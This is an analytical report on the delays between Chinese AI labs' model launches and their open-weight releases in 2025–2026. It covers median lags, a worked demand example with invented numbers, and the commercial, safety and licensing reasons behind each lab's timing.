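The three 2025 entries dated only by month still have a lag of zero, because the labs introduced those models as open. For instance, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* presents K2 Thinking as an open model from the day Moonshot announced it. Kimi K3 is the best documented of the delayed models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* traces the launch to Moonshot's blog index and X post, both dated 16 July, and gives 27 July for the weights.

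According to Xataka, Z.ai promised to release the GLM-5.3 weights two weeks after the launch, and did so. The sources support the length of this wait better than the dates of the launch and the release.

Of the short lags, the one for DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 is the least certain. When the model launched, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could reach it only through an API and could not confirm that DeepSeek meant to publish the weights. He later added that they were on Hugging Face, but not when they arrived. By 17 August he was giving the model's size as 1.7 trillion parameters, the same figure he gives for the download, so the weights were probably out by then.

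DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October and has published the new weights, but its page for them shows no release date, so the update is not in the table.

### Dates that shift by a day or more

Beijing is fifteen hours ahead of California in summer, so the same event often has two dates. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) and on 17 July according to Scientific American. ChinaTalk dated DeepSeek's V4 preview to 23 April, while DeepSeek's own record gives 24 April. The name V4-Pro-0813 refers to 13 August, but Willison was using the model on the 12th.

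These differences cancel out if both dates use the same time zone. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch to 24 October and its weights release to 5 November. Metro Libre gives 23 October and 4 November. Both gaps are twelve days, but taking the launch date from one source and the weights date from the other would give eleven or thirteen. A one-day error hardly matters for a two-week wait, but it can make a same-day release look like a one-day delay.

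Previews cause larger errors because the model customers first tried may not be the one they later download. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4-Pro preview in April and the finished version's weights in August. DeepSeek reported scores of 12.8 for the preview and 62.7 for the finished version on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, according to Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents*. Treating the two versions as one model could give a lag of zero or 111 days from the April launch, depending on whether the April or August weights are counted. Each version has its own row in the table.

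Such a change does not always alter the number of parameters. According to DeepSeek, V4-Flash-0731 has the same architecture and size as the April preview and differs only in its post-training. Customers kept using the same model name in the API.

Qwen3.8-Max has the longest lag in the table, but the figure is doubtful because the twenty-three days run from a preview rather than the full launch. In late July, Xinhua reported that Alibaba would soon launch the model fully and open its weights, which suggests that Alibaba planned to do the two together. Counted from the full launch, the lag could be close to zero. For a customer who wanted the files, though, the wait began with the preview, when the model could be used but not downloaded. The end date is also uncertain by about a day, since Park gives 12 August and other accounts give the 13th.

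The table counts from the named launch, because until then customers did not know what they were waiting for. Counting from the anonymous "Pony Alpha" and "Ox Alpha" trials instead would change the lag from zero to five days for GLM-5 and from zero to roughly seven days for GLM-5.3-Flash.

News coverage can also obscure the lag by treating the weight release as the model's debut. OODA Loop's *AI joins the 8 hour work day* says GLM-5.1 was unveiled on the day its weights came out. But AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), which describes the situation in early April, lists the model as unreleased. GLM-5.1's lag was therefore longer than zero, but there is no exact figure for it.

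A model can have a page on Hugging Face before its files are available there. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown with almost two days left until the release, and 230 people had signed up to be notified.

### The medians

The median is the middle value when the lags are listed in order, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of lags. It suits this data better than the mean because it can include the two models whose weights have not appeared. Their eventual lags are unknown, so a mean that includes them can't be calculated. But they belong at the long end of the list, and the median doesn't depend on exactly how long they turn out to be.

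| Period and models | Median, published models only | Median, with unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all | 0 days (5 models) | 0 days (5 models) |
| January to June 2026, all | 0 days (6 models) | 0 days (7 models) |
| July to November 2026, all | Under 5 days (11 models) | 11 days (13 models) |
| July to November 2026, flagships | 11.5 days (8 models) | 13 days (10 models) |

All five lags in 2025 were zero. DeepSeek's log also lists five smaller updates that year, from V3-0324 in March to V3.2-Exp in September. Including them would raise the median above zero only if the weights for all five came out after launch.

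For the first half of 2026, the known lags are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 days. The lag for GLM-5.1 is unknown, and Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba decided not to release, counts as the longest. The median of the seven is still zero, but it would rise to as much as three days if GLM-5's lag were counted from the Pony Alpha trial.

The median also depends on which models are counted. AI Productivity's list from early April also included MiniMax-M2.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, Qwen3.6 and two "Turbo" versions of GLM-5. Adding any two of these would raise the median above zero. Adding other omitted models would lower it again, possibly including Kimi K2.6, whose weights were public by late April. AI Productivity gives little detail and no launch dates, so the spring median can't be stated precisely. A median of zero means that same-day release was still common in those months, but customers could no longer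 count on it.

From July to November, five of the eleven published models had their weights released on launch day, V4-Pro-0813 took less than five days, and the other five took 11, 12, 14, 16 and 23 days. The median is therefore V4-Pro-0813's lag, which is uncertain but under five days. Including Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, whose weights have not been released, more than doubles the median to eleven days, the lag for Kimi K3. This assumes that GLM-5.4 also takes more than eleven days.

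Labs released the weights of ten of the eleven models either on the day of launch or at least eleven days later, so a median of a few days describes almost none of them.

Most of the long waits were for flagship models. The last row of the table covers only flagships, so it leaves out V4-Flash-0731, GLM-5.3-Flash and the Hy4 preview. It includes V4.1-Flash despite the name, because DeepSeek (2026) presented that model as better than V4-Pro in performance, cost and speed. From shortest to longest, the flagship lags are 0, 0, under 5, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 23, followed by the two models whose weights are unreleased. The median of these ten values is 13, the average of the fifth and sixth.

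The flagship median changes little when the doubtful entries are revised. Counting Qwen3.8-Max's delay from its full launch reduces that delay to zero, which lowers the flagship median from 13 days to 11.5. The same change would cut the median for all thirteen models from 11 days to less than 5, so about 12 days for a flagship is the safer summary.

### Models whose weights never appeared

A researcher who starts from Hugging Face and works backward to the launch dates will miss models whose weights aren't there, such as Qwen3.7-Max. If a lab publishes the models it can release quickly and holds back the difficult ones, the average wait could appear to shorten even as the lab publishes less of what it launches.

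It is hard to say how long to keep counting the wait when a model's weights have not been released. Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4 were both recent in late November, and a wait of a few weeks was ordinary by then. By contrast, Alibaba decided in May not to release the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, according to Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Willison cites. Thompson calls the release of Qwen3.8-Max a reversal of that decision. Once Qwen3.8-Max was free to download, the older model had lost most of its value to anyone who wanted the weights.

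Some closed models are closely related to open ones. In February Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B and sold a hosted version called Qwen3.5-Plus. Junyang Lin, then a researcher on the team, said that the hosted version was the same model with a longer context, a search tool and a code interpreter. Counting Qwen3.5-Plus as a withheld model would therefore exaggerate how much Alibaba kept closed. GLM-5 Turbo, which Z.ai launched in March under a proprietary licence only, is a better example of a withheld model, as is GLM-5V-Turbo, a vision model whose weights Z.ai still had not released in mid-June.

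Including all such variants would raise the medians for 2026, perhaps by a lot. But 2025 would then have to be counted just as thoroughly, and companies such as ByteDance kept their main models closed all that year. The comparison between the two years is sound only for labs that were already releasing the weights of their flagship models, and for those labs the change is large.

### Waits with a date and waits without one

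Labs gave a date for the weights at three of the launches in the table, and they kept all three promises. Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on the date it had named at launch. At the Kimi K3.1 Pro launch, it promised the weights by 4 November and published them that day. Z.ai gave itself two weeks for GLM-5.3. The three waits lasted 11, 12 and 14 days.

With a promise like that, a company that wants to run Kimi on its own machines can test the model through the API, reserve hardware for the release day and decide that a twelve-day wait is no reason to switch suppliers. Third-party hosts can prepare in much the same way. On the day the K3 weights appeared, OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers.

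Vaguer promises took longer to fulfil. Tencent promised the finished Hy4 in the "coming days" and took sixteen. Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8-Max "soon" and did so about twenty-three days after the preview. This compares only two vague promises with three more specific ones, so the gap may be chance, but it would make sense for a lab to name a date only when it knows what remains to be done.

Z.ai plans to publish GLM-5.4's weights once it has finished its safety measures, but Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026) reported no date for the release. In the meantime, customers can use the model through Z.ai's coding subscription and chat service. Z.ai has also said that a significantly larger model will be ready soon, so GLM-5.4 could lose its place as the flagship before its weights are out. MiniMax's plan for M4 is more specific, with a rough time but no exact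 day.

Open-ended promises to release models had different results in spring 2026. According to AI Productivity, the labs behind the models it listed all said in similar words that the models needed more work and would be open eventually. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 on 7 April, at most about a week later. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.6 family on 22 April. GLM-5V-Turbo was still closed two months after that.

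DeepSeek (2026) announced V4-Pro-0813's features and new prices without mentioning weights, but the company then published them. Willison had guessed that it would, because it had released the weights for the April and July versions. A lab's past releases can help customers guess whether it will publish a model's weights when the announcement doesn't mention them, but they don't show when it will.

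### Which releases slowed down

The slowdown had little effect on DeepSeek or the small models, so it was not general. DeepSeek published the weights for V4.1-Flash on the day the model launched in September 2026, as it had done with R1 in January 2025. Its only measured delay was a few days, for V4-Pro-0813.

The other four labs in the table have all changed how they release flagships, in different ways. Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and K2.5 at launch, but waited eleven days with K3 and twelve with K3.1 Pro. It set both dates beforehand and the waits were nearly equal, which suggests a policy. Z.ai's waits have grown with each version, from none for GLM-5 to three days for GLM-5.2, fourteen for GLM-5.3 and an indefinite period for GLM-5.4. Tencent released the weights for Hy3 and the Hy4 preview at launch, but held those for the finished Hy4 for sixteen days. Alibaba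 has alternated, opening its large model in February, keeping the next one closed in May, opening another in August and keeping Qwen4-Max closed in November.

Almost all the labs release the weights of their small models at launch. Alibaba did so with Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August and the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on 25 August, three days before those of the larger GLM-5.3, which had been on sale for eleven days by then.

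But size alone does not explain the split. GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all have about 750 billion parameters, yet the wait for the weights went from nothing to two weeks. DeepSeek released the weights of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro preview on launch day, and Tencent did the same with its 770-billion-parameter Hy4 preview.

Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, not the technical work of releasing them. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so hosts already had software that could run it.

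Labs now tend to delay releasing the weights of their best models, while releasing those of lesser models at launch. DeepSeek is the main exception. This pattern is based on ten flagship models from five labs over five months, so a few releases could still change it. If Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.4 in December and Moonshot released those of its next model at launch, the delays in autumn 2026 would look more like an interruption than a new norm.

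The waits are still short compared with the time a model spends as its lab's newest flagship. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest flagship for 99 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, and its weights were unavailable for the first 11 days, about 11% of that time. GLM-5.2's weights were unavailable for 3 of its 62 days (about 5%), and GLM-5.3's for 14 of its 101 days (about 14%).

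## Why demand for a lab's own service can slow the release

In 2026, most of the delayed weights belonged to flagships, the models a lab can charge most for, which suggests a commercial reason for the delay. Until the weights are public, other companies need the lab's permission to sell the model, and each day of delay protects more sales if the model is popular. This explanation fits poorly when a lab can't serve everyone who wants to pay, and Z.ai and Moonshot both turned customers away in 2026.

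### The argument, premise by premise

The argument holds only if serving a model earns money, which became true for Z.ai within about a year. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 29 million yuan from its API and other cloud services in the first half of 2025, 15% of the total. The rest came from models installed on customers' own machines. A year later, cloud services brought in 825 million yuan (about $123 million), or 86.5% of revenue. Their gross margin rose by about 25 percentage points to 24.6%, so it must have been near zero a year earlier. When Z.ai published GLM-4.5 in July 2025, it lost almost no profit if an API customer moved to another host, but by mid-2026 the same move would have reduced its profit.

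The argument also assumes that other hosts take some of those customers once the weights are out. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said this happens in AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, a podcast interview from around the end of 2025. "It's hard to get revenue when you open-source your model", he said, because the lab then has to compete on speed and stability. Li said he would accept 5% of all the serving of GLM models, as long as GLM became famous enough. A lab that expects to keep a small share of the serving after release has a lot to gain from the days before it, when it is the only host.

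If both premises hold, each day of delay protects part of that day's sales, and the amount grows with demand.

Demand could also slow a release by taking up staff time and chips. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert said that supporting paying companies changes what a lab focuses on, even among staff who don't deal with customers. His co-host, Florian Brand, said Chinese labs had few users compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, which left them more chips for training. Both were explaining why Chinese models had become so good, and neither applied the point to release dates.

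In a passage reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek says it uses all the machines in its serving system to answer users during the busy daytime hours, then moves some of them to research and training at night. If the service stayed busy all night, DeepSeek would lose that training time, which would mainly delay its next model. But a shortage of training chips is a reason to publish a finished model's weights sooner, because every customer who moves to another host frees some of the lab's machines.

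Staff time matters more for a very large model. Lambert recalled that Chinese labs used to release weights "within hours to days, maybe a week" after the last reinforcement learning run, which supports Li's account of Z.ai in 2025. He expected a model of Kimi K3's size to require much more engineering work from hosts. Brand replied that labs now give partners the weights in advance, and that patches for serving software are ready days or even weeks before the release. The engineers who help those partners may also keep an overloaded service running, though neither man said this had delayed a release.

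Analysts have made the commercial argument more openly than the labs have. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* cited new closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai and argued that the teams needed to make money. It said that Chinese labs had far less investment than American ones, that the government had praised open source without paying for it, and that small open models would not cover the cost of huge computing clusters. Another commentary from that spring, *Chinese AI model delays end casual open-weight era*, attributed delays in releasing weights to both commercial incentives and trouble with unfamiliar chips.

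ChinaTalk was explaining why a lab would keep a model closed, which is a bigger step than delaying its weights. One reader replied that the closed models were an early blip in a slow move towards a mixture of open and closed releases. The next few months fit the reader's view better, since Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all published flagships that summer after selling access to them. Neither Li nor any of these commentators said that a particular lab held back finished weights because its service was busy, so that link is an inference from the incentives.

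### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentive. Suppose a lab has enough chips to serve 100 units of demand a day, and that releasing the weights sends 40% of all demand to other hosts. The price stays the same, and customers the lab can't serve go without the model.

| Daily demand | Lab's sales before release | Lab's sales after release | Sales lost by releasing | Demand unmet before release |
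|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Before the release, the lab's daily sales are the smaller of demand, D, and its capacity of 100. After the release, only 60% of demand still comes to the lab, so its daily sales are the smaller of 0.6D and 100. Releasing the model therefore reduces daily sales by min(D, 100) − min(0.6D, 100).

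The loss grows with demand until the lab's chips are full and then shrinks, so exclusivity is worth most to a lab whose demand just fills its capacity. At a demand of 150, the lab was already turning away 50 units, so waiting customers replace most of those who leave. From a demand of about 167 upwards, the customers who stay are enough to fill all the lab's chips, and the release causes no loss.

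Raising money to buy more chips can give a lab a stronger reason to delay a release, because the lab then has more sales to lose. Suppose demand is 150 units a day and would fall to 90 after a release. A lab with capacity for 100 units would lose 10 units of daily sales by releasing. If it raised its capacity to 150, it would lose 60.

Demand also varies over the day, as DeepSeek's night-time switching shows. Li told AI Proem that Z.ai sells its subscription worldwide partly to avoid a rush at some hours and idle machines at night. If demand is 150 for half the day and 60 for the other half, the lab loses 10 units in the busy hours and 24 in the quiet ones, for an average of 17. Overload at peak times therefore weakens the incentive to delay the release but doesn't remove it.

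The loss also depends on the assumption that 40% of demand leaves. If a model is so large that few companies can host it and only 10% of demand leaves, the loss never exceeds 10 units. On this reasoning, labs should worry least about releasing their largest models. But some very large models had long waits before release, so either their makers expected strong competition from other hosts or something else caused the delay.

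### Prices and impatient rivals

The example assumes a fixed price, but a lab with twice as many customers as it can serve could raise its price until the queue disappeared. Raising the price is harder once other hosts sell the same model. If a release forced the lab to cut its price by 10%, it would lose the value of 10 units a day, even at a demand of 200. The zero in the last row is therefore too low if hosts compete on price.

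At first, most providers charged the same as the labs for K3 and GLM-5.2. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter the day its weights came out, and most matched Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists nine providers for GLM-5.2 a day after its weights came out. Almost all of them charged $1.40 and $4.40, the prices that *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives for Z.ai's own API.

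K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which may have discouraged discounts. But hosts of GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence has no such condition, still matched Z.ai's price. Hosts may have had no reason to charge less while chips were scarce. These are list prices from one marketplace in the first day or so, and hosts can also compete by serving the model faster.

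Dubach argues in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open weights limit API prices even if most customers never run the model themselves. In 2026, that limit was high enough for Z.ai to charge more while publishing the weights of GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter because of strong demand, according to *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom*. By late August, its average API price had risen about 101% since the start of the year, and the number of tokens it served had grown more than fortyfold. Some of the rise in the average price may reflect customers choosing more expensive models.

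A lab that waits also loses attention, because Chinese labs replace their models quickly. Z.ai counts six versions of GLM, from 4.6 to 5.3, in about eleven months. K3 had been on sale for 27 days when DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro on 12 August. According to Cheng in *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*, V4-Pro scored lower than K3 overall but cost less than a tenth as much per task. Moonshot had released K3's weights eleven days after K3 went on sale. If it had waited until mid-August, developers would have had a much cheaper new model to compare with K3 on the day the weights came out.

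A model's early days are valuable for both sales and attention, so a lab that cares about both might be the only seller for a week or two and then publish the model. Most of the measured waits in late 2026 were about that long. But safety tests or help for hosts could take a similar time, so the length of a wait doesn't show why the lab waited.

### Kimi K3 and the subscription pause

Moonshot provides the clearest test because demand for its service surged after it had promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 19 July, three days after launching Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and nearly filled its computing cluster, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

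Moonshot gave all its available computing power to existing subscribers. It planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). It had done so by late August. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quoted a post that read "our GPUs are feeling it". Brand, who had bought the $200 monthly plan about a day after the launch, told Lambert that his service was fairly good but many others complained of constant API errors.

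Moonshot then released the weights on 27 July, as promised. It had chosen that date before the surge, so the surge neither caused the eleven-day wait nor extended it. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which a lab decides to hold the weights for longer because its service has filled up.

Moonshot may still have planned a period of exclusive sales. It had expected less demand, perhaps about as much as its chips could handle, and exclusivity is worth most at that level of demand. Once it was turning customers away, it had little to lose by publishing the weights early and could have sent some of those customers to other hosts. It kept to its schedule anyway, possibly because the release was not ready. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Brand said that just loading the weights would take a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips, so hosts had a lot to prepare. Moonshot may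 also have wanted the customers it turned away to come back when it had more chips. Its public statements don't establish whether it planned a period of exclusive sales.

Moonshot's previous release shows that having a subscription to sell was not enough to cause a delay. On 12 June it launched K2.7-Code, a smaller coding model, and published the weights the same day. It promoted the model together with Kimi Code, a coding agent with plans from $19 a month, according to Digital Applied (2026). When it launched K3 five weeks later, it delayed the weights. K3 was much stronger, which made exclusive sales worth more, but it was also much larger and harder for hosts to run, so either could explain the delay.

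Later events only partly support Kyle Chan's idea that outside hosts can serve the customers a lab has no room for. Several hosts offered K3 at once, but by late August it was missing from OpenRouter's ten most used models, although K2.5 and K2.6 had appeared in the rankings soon after their releases. Cheng suggests that K3's price and a shortage of computing capacity may have limited its use. Leung (2026) also notes that most users can't afford the hardware to run K3 themselves. If so, outside hosts probably took few customers from Moonshot and did little to relieve its overload.

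Moonshot's revenue has grown quickly under both kinds of release. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and similar income over a full year, passed $100 million in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). It reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. Anyone could download K2.5 throughout that time. By August, the first full month in which K3 was also free to download, annualised revenue was about $1 billion, judging by the valuation multiple in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. Publishing weights clearly did not stop the company from growing, but nobody can observe how much it would have earned by keeping them private.

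### Subscribers first at Z.ai

Z.ai ran short of chips even when it had no exclusive period. It published GLM-5's weights on launch day in February, so other hosts could sell the model from the start. Demand for Z.ai's own service still used up nearly all its computing power, and the company temporarily stopped selling its Coding Plan, a flat-rate subscription for programmers. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) describes the plan as the company's main product. Z.ai probably lost few sales to the open release during the shortage, because it could not have served many more customers.

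In June, Z.ai gave subscribers to its Coding Plan, which costs between $12.60 and $112 a month, access to GLM-5.2 three days before it published the weights. Such a short head start can be profitable when a lab sells subscriptions, but not when it charges by the token. Li told AI Proem that API customers easily switch to another model the next day, while a subscriber pays for the whole month even after using the service only once or twice. A programmer who subscribes on the first day to try a new model therefore brings in a month's revenue, even if the same model is available elsewhere a few days later.

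This is an inference from Li's remarks about pricing. Z.ai could also have used the three days to see how the model behaved with a limited group of customers before opening it to everyone.

The link between demand and delay is weaker for GLM-5.3, whose weights followed two weeks after its launch in August. At the end of that month, Z.ai acknowledged that limited computing power was slowing its move to cloud services and hurting quality at busy times, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. A lab short of computing power gains less from preventing other companies from hosting its model. Z.ai attributed the longer wait to a security review, which explains it better than revenue does.

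By 16 September the company had raised more money, and its managers told investors that computing power was no longer a major constraint on short-term revenue growth. In the example's table, Z.ai had moved from the lower rows back towards the middle, where releasing costs most. GLM-5.4 launched two months later without a date for its weights. Z.ai again says it needs to finish safety work, which may well be true, but this time it also had a commercial reason to take longer.

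Z.ai has also found a way to use other companies' chips without publishing a model first. It has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud providers in China and abroad, which will run its models as a managed service, and it expected the first income from them in October. If a cloud company paid the lab a quarter of its sales, the lab would recover the value of 10 of the 40 units it loses at a demand of 100. Such deals mean a lab would lose less money by releasing a model publicly, since some hosts would keep paying. They also make a public release less necessary, because a lab that needs more computing power can give the weights privately to a few paying partners. This weakens Chan's argument that scarce chips favour openness.

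### DeepSeek's low prices

DeepSeek has mostly avoided delays, and it charges far less than its rivals. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $15 from Kimi K3, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At DeepSeek's price, other hosts have little room to undercut it, and it has little revenue per customer to protect. DeepSeek was also short of advanced chips when it launched V4 in April, so releasing the weights probably lost it few customers it could have served.

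DeepSeek's service can be profitable even at low prices. In early 2025 the company estimated that serving V3 and R1 would cost $87,072 a day if it rented its chips at $2 an hour. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that it would have earned $562,027 a day by charging R1's price for every token. Its real income was lower, because the app and website were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers got discounts at night. Even the theoretical income is only about $205 million a year. But the estimate shows that DeepSeek knew serving could be very profitable, and it had given R1's weights away on the first day.

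The revenue argument doesn't explain every release. As DeepSeek shows, a lab with a popular model and a potentially profitable service can still publish at once if it cares more about something else or doesn't need the money yet. DeepSeek could afford to do this partly because it grew out of a hedge fund.

### Revenue and stock-market listings

Other labs need the money more urgently. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million. Analysts expected its full-year revenue to reach 5 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Z.ai and MiniMax have raised large sums from investors since going public, and Moonshot plans to go public too.

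| Lab | Annualised revenue in August 2026 | Stock-market listing | Money raised in 2026, besides any listing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Shares worth HK$31.4 billion in July and HK$15.7 billion in September; convertible bonds of about 20.1 billion yuan announced | Ekonomim; Yicai Global |
| MiniMax | $800 million | Hong Kong, January 2026 | 35.6 million new shares; convertible bonds of HK$6.5 billion | Ekonomim; CnTechPost; Cheng |
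| Moonshot | About $1 billion | Planned for early 2027 | About $3 billion from January to May; later private rounds, the latest at a valuation of about $50 billion | Sacra; Cheng |

A stock market listing could lengthen the wait by pressuring a lab to show more revenue from its own service. Z.ai told investors in September that it expected annual recurring revenue of $3 billion by year-end, up from an earlier forecast of $2.4 billion. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion. A few weeks of exclusive sales just before a reporting date or a share sale would help a lab meet such targets.

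The dates don't match this explanation well. Z.ai's shares began trading on 8 January, and the next month it published GLM-5's weights on the day the model launched. Moonshot was still private when it held back K3's weights, although it was reportedly preparing to list. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote to staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and no urgent need to go public.

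Investors have not obviously punished labs for giving models away. Z.ai's share price reached its record on 26 June, ten days after the company published GLM-5.2's weights. It had fallen by about 75% by mid-September. One of the shocks in that period was a selloff in Chinese AI stocks, which Caixin Global's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) attributes to K3's low price compared with American models. Shareholders seem to worry at least as much about a rival with a better or cheaper model as about other hosts selling access to a model the lab has already released.

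A stock market listing probably affects release timing mainly through the chips it pays for. By the end of June, Z.ai had spent more than 93% of the money from its January listing, much of it on research and computing. Later share sales eased a computing shortage that had limited how many customers it could serve, and so how many sales it lost by releasing models openly. If Moonshot spends its new money the same way, it will be able to serve more of its customers itself, and will lose more sales each time it releases a flagship model's weights on launch day.

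DeepSeek may soon face the same choice. It took the unusual step of raising outside capital in 2026. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) cites media reports from July that DeepSeek was also heading for a stock-market listing. In September, DeepSeek still published V4.1-Flash's weights on launch day.

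## Flagships kept closed and licences that limit hosting

To protect its sales for more than a few weeks, a lab can keep its best model closed permanently or publish the weights under a licence that requires other hosts to pay. Alibaba did both within about three months in 2026. It modelled its August licence on Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.

### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba calls its most capable models Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Alibaba had sold them only through its API and chat app since the line began in January 2025. The newsletter AI Central says Alibaba began keeping its top models closed with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by Graham Webster of Stanford in Transpacifica, places Alibaba's first proprietary top model in spring 2026. The dates probably differ because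 Alibaba was also publishing large models outside the Max line, so it wasn't always clear which model was its best.

Early in 2026 Alibaba was still publishing the weights of almost all its other models. Between 16 February and 2 March it released the weights of eight Qwen3.5 models, from 397 billion parameters down to 0.8 billion, according to the Qwen team's release log. About a month later it launched three models in three days without weights: an upgraded image generator, the multimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni and the agent model Qwen3.6-Plus. AI Central reports that Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

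Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May, also as a closed model. Alibaba Cloud presented it at a summit in Hangzhou alongside a new chip and a rebuilt cloud platform, which suggests that the company saw the model as a way to get customers to rent its machines. At about the same time, Alibaba began charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* connects these moves with a change of leadership in the Qwen team and concludes that Alibaba wanted revenue more than wide adoption. The Financial Times also reported that Alibaba was putting revenue first, according to AI Productivity's *Alibaba Pivots Away from Open-Source AI to Focus on Revenue*.

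Alibaba reversed the policy with its next flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. It launched the model in full on 3 August and scheduled the weights for the following week (Alibaba, 2026). The weights were released on 12 August, nine days after the full launch, although the July reports had left open the possibility of almost no delay.

The downloadable model was also a reduced version of the hosted one. The Qwen team's model card describes a text-only model that always reasons before it answers. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first, handles a million tokens by default and has built-in tools. After 12 August, companies therefore still could not run Alibaba's best vision model on their own machines. Moonshot did not reduce K3 in this way, and its published weights include a vision component.

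Similarly, Z.ai published the text-only GLM-5.2 but not its vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo. ByteDance's top products were still closed in July, according to Webster, and the company has not reversed course as Alibaba did.

Keeping a model closed is riskier for a small company. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the newsletter Interconnected says it was received so poorly that the company decided to open later generations. Alibaba and ByteDance could offer a closed model to the millions of customers they already had.

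### Why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

Competition is the best-supported explanation. In May, Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. About a month later, in June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which customers could download instead of buying access to Alibaba's model. Artificial Analysis later changed the tests, and on the version in use in August, GLM-5.2 scored 53 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 47.

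Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the same index and Kimi K3 scored 60. If Alibaba had kept its model closed, it would have been selling a model slightly weaker than Kimi K3, which any company with enough chips could run. Alibaba also cut the price of output from $7.50 per million tokens for Qwen3.7-Max to $6 for Qwen3.8-Max. Even Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, scored 52, higher than the flagship that Alibaba had refused to release in May.

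The dates are also consistent with Alibaba responding to Moonshot. Moonshot promised K3's weights on 16 July, and by 20 July commentators were discussing Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max. Four days is enough time to change a release plan, though far too short to train a model.

Willison relays Ben Thompson's theory that a recent speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the decision. The timing fits, but nobody has produced a statement from Alibaba linking the decision to the speech.

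Cloud sales could justify either policy, because an open model can attract cloud customers and a closed one is available to them only from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud reported quarterly revenue of 43.3 billion yuan ($6.2 billion), up 36% on a year earlier, with sales of AI products more than doubling. This income helps Alibaba afford to give a model away, but it doesn't explain why the company changed its policy in July.

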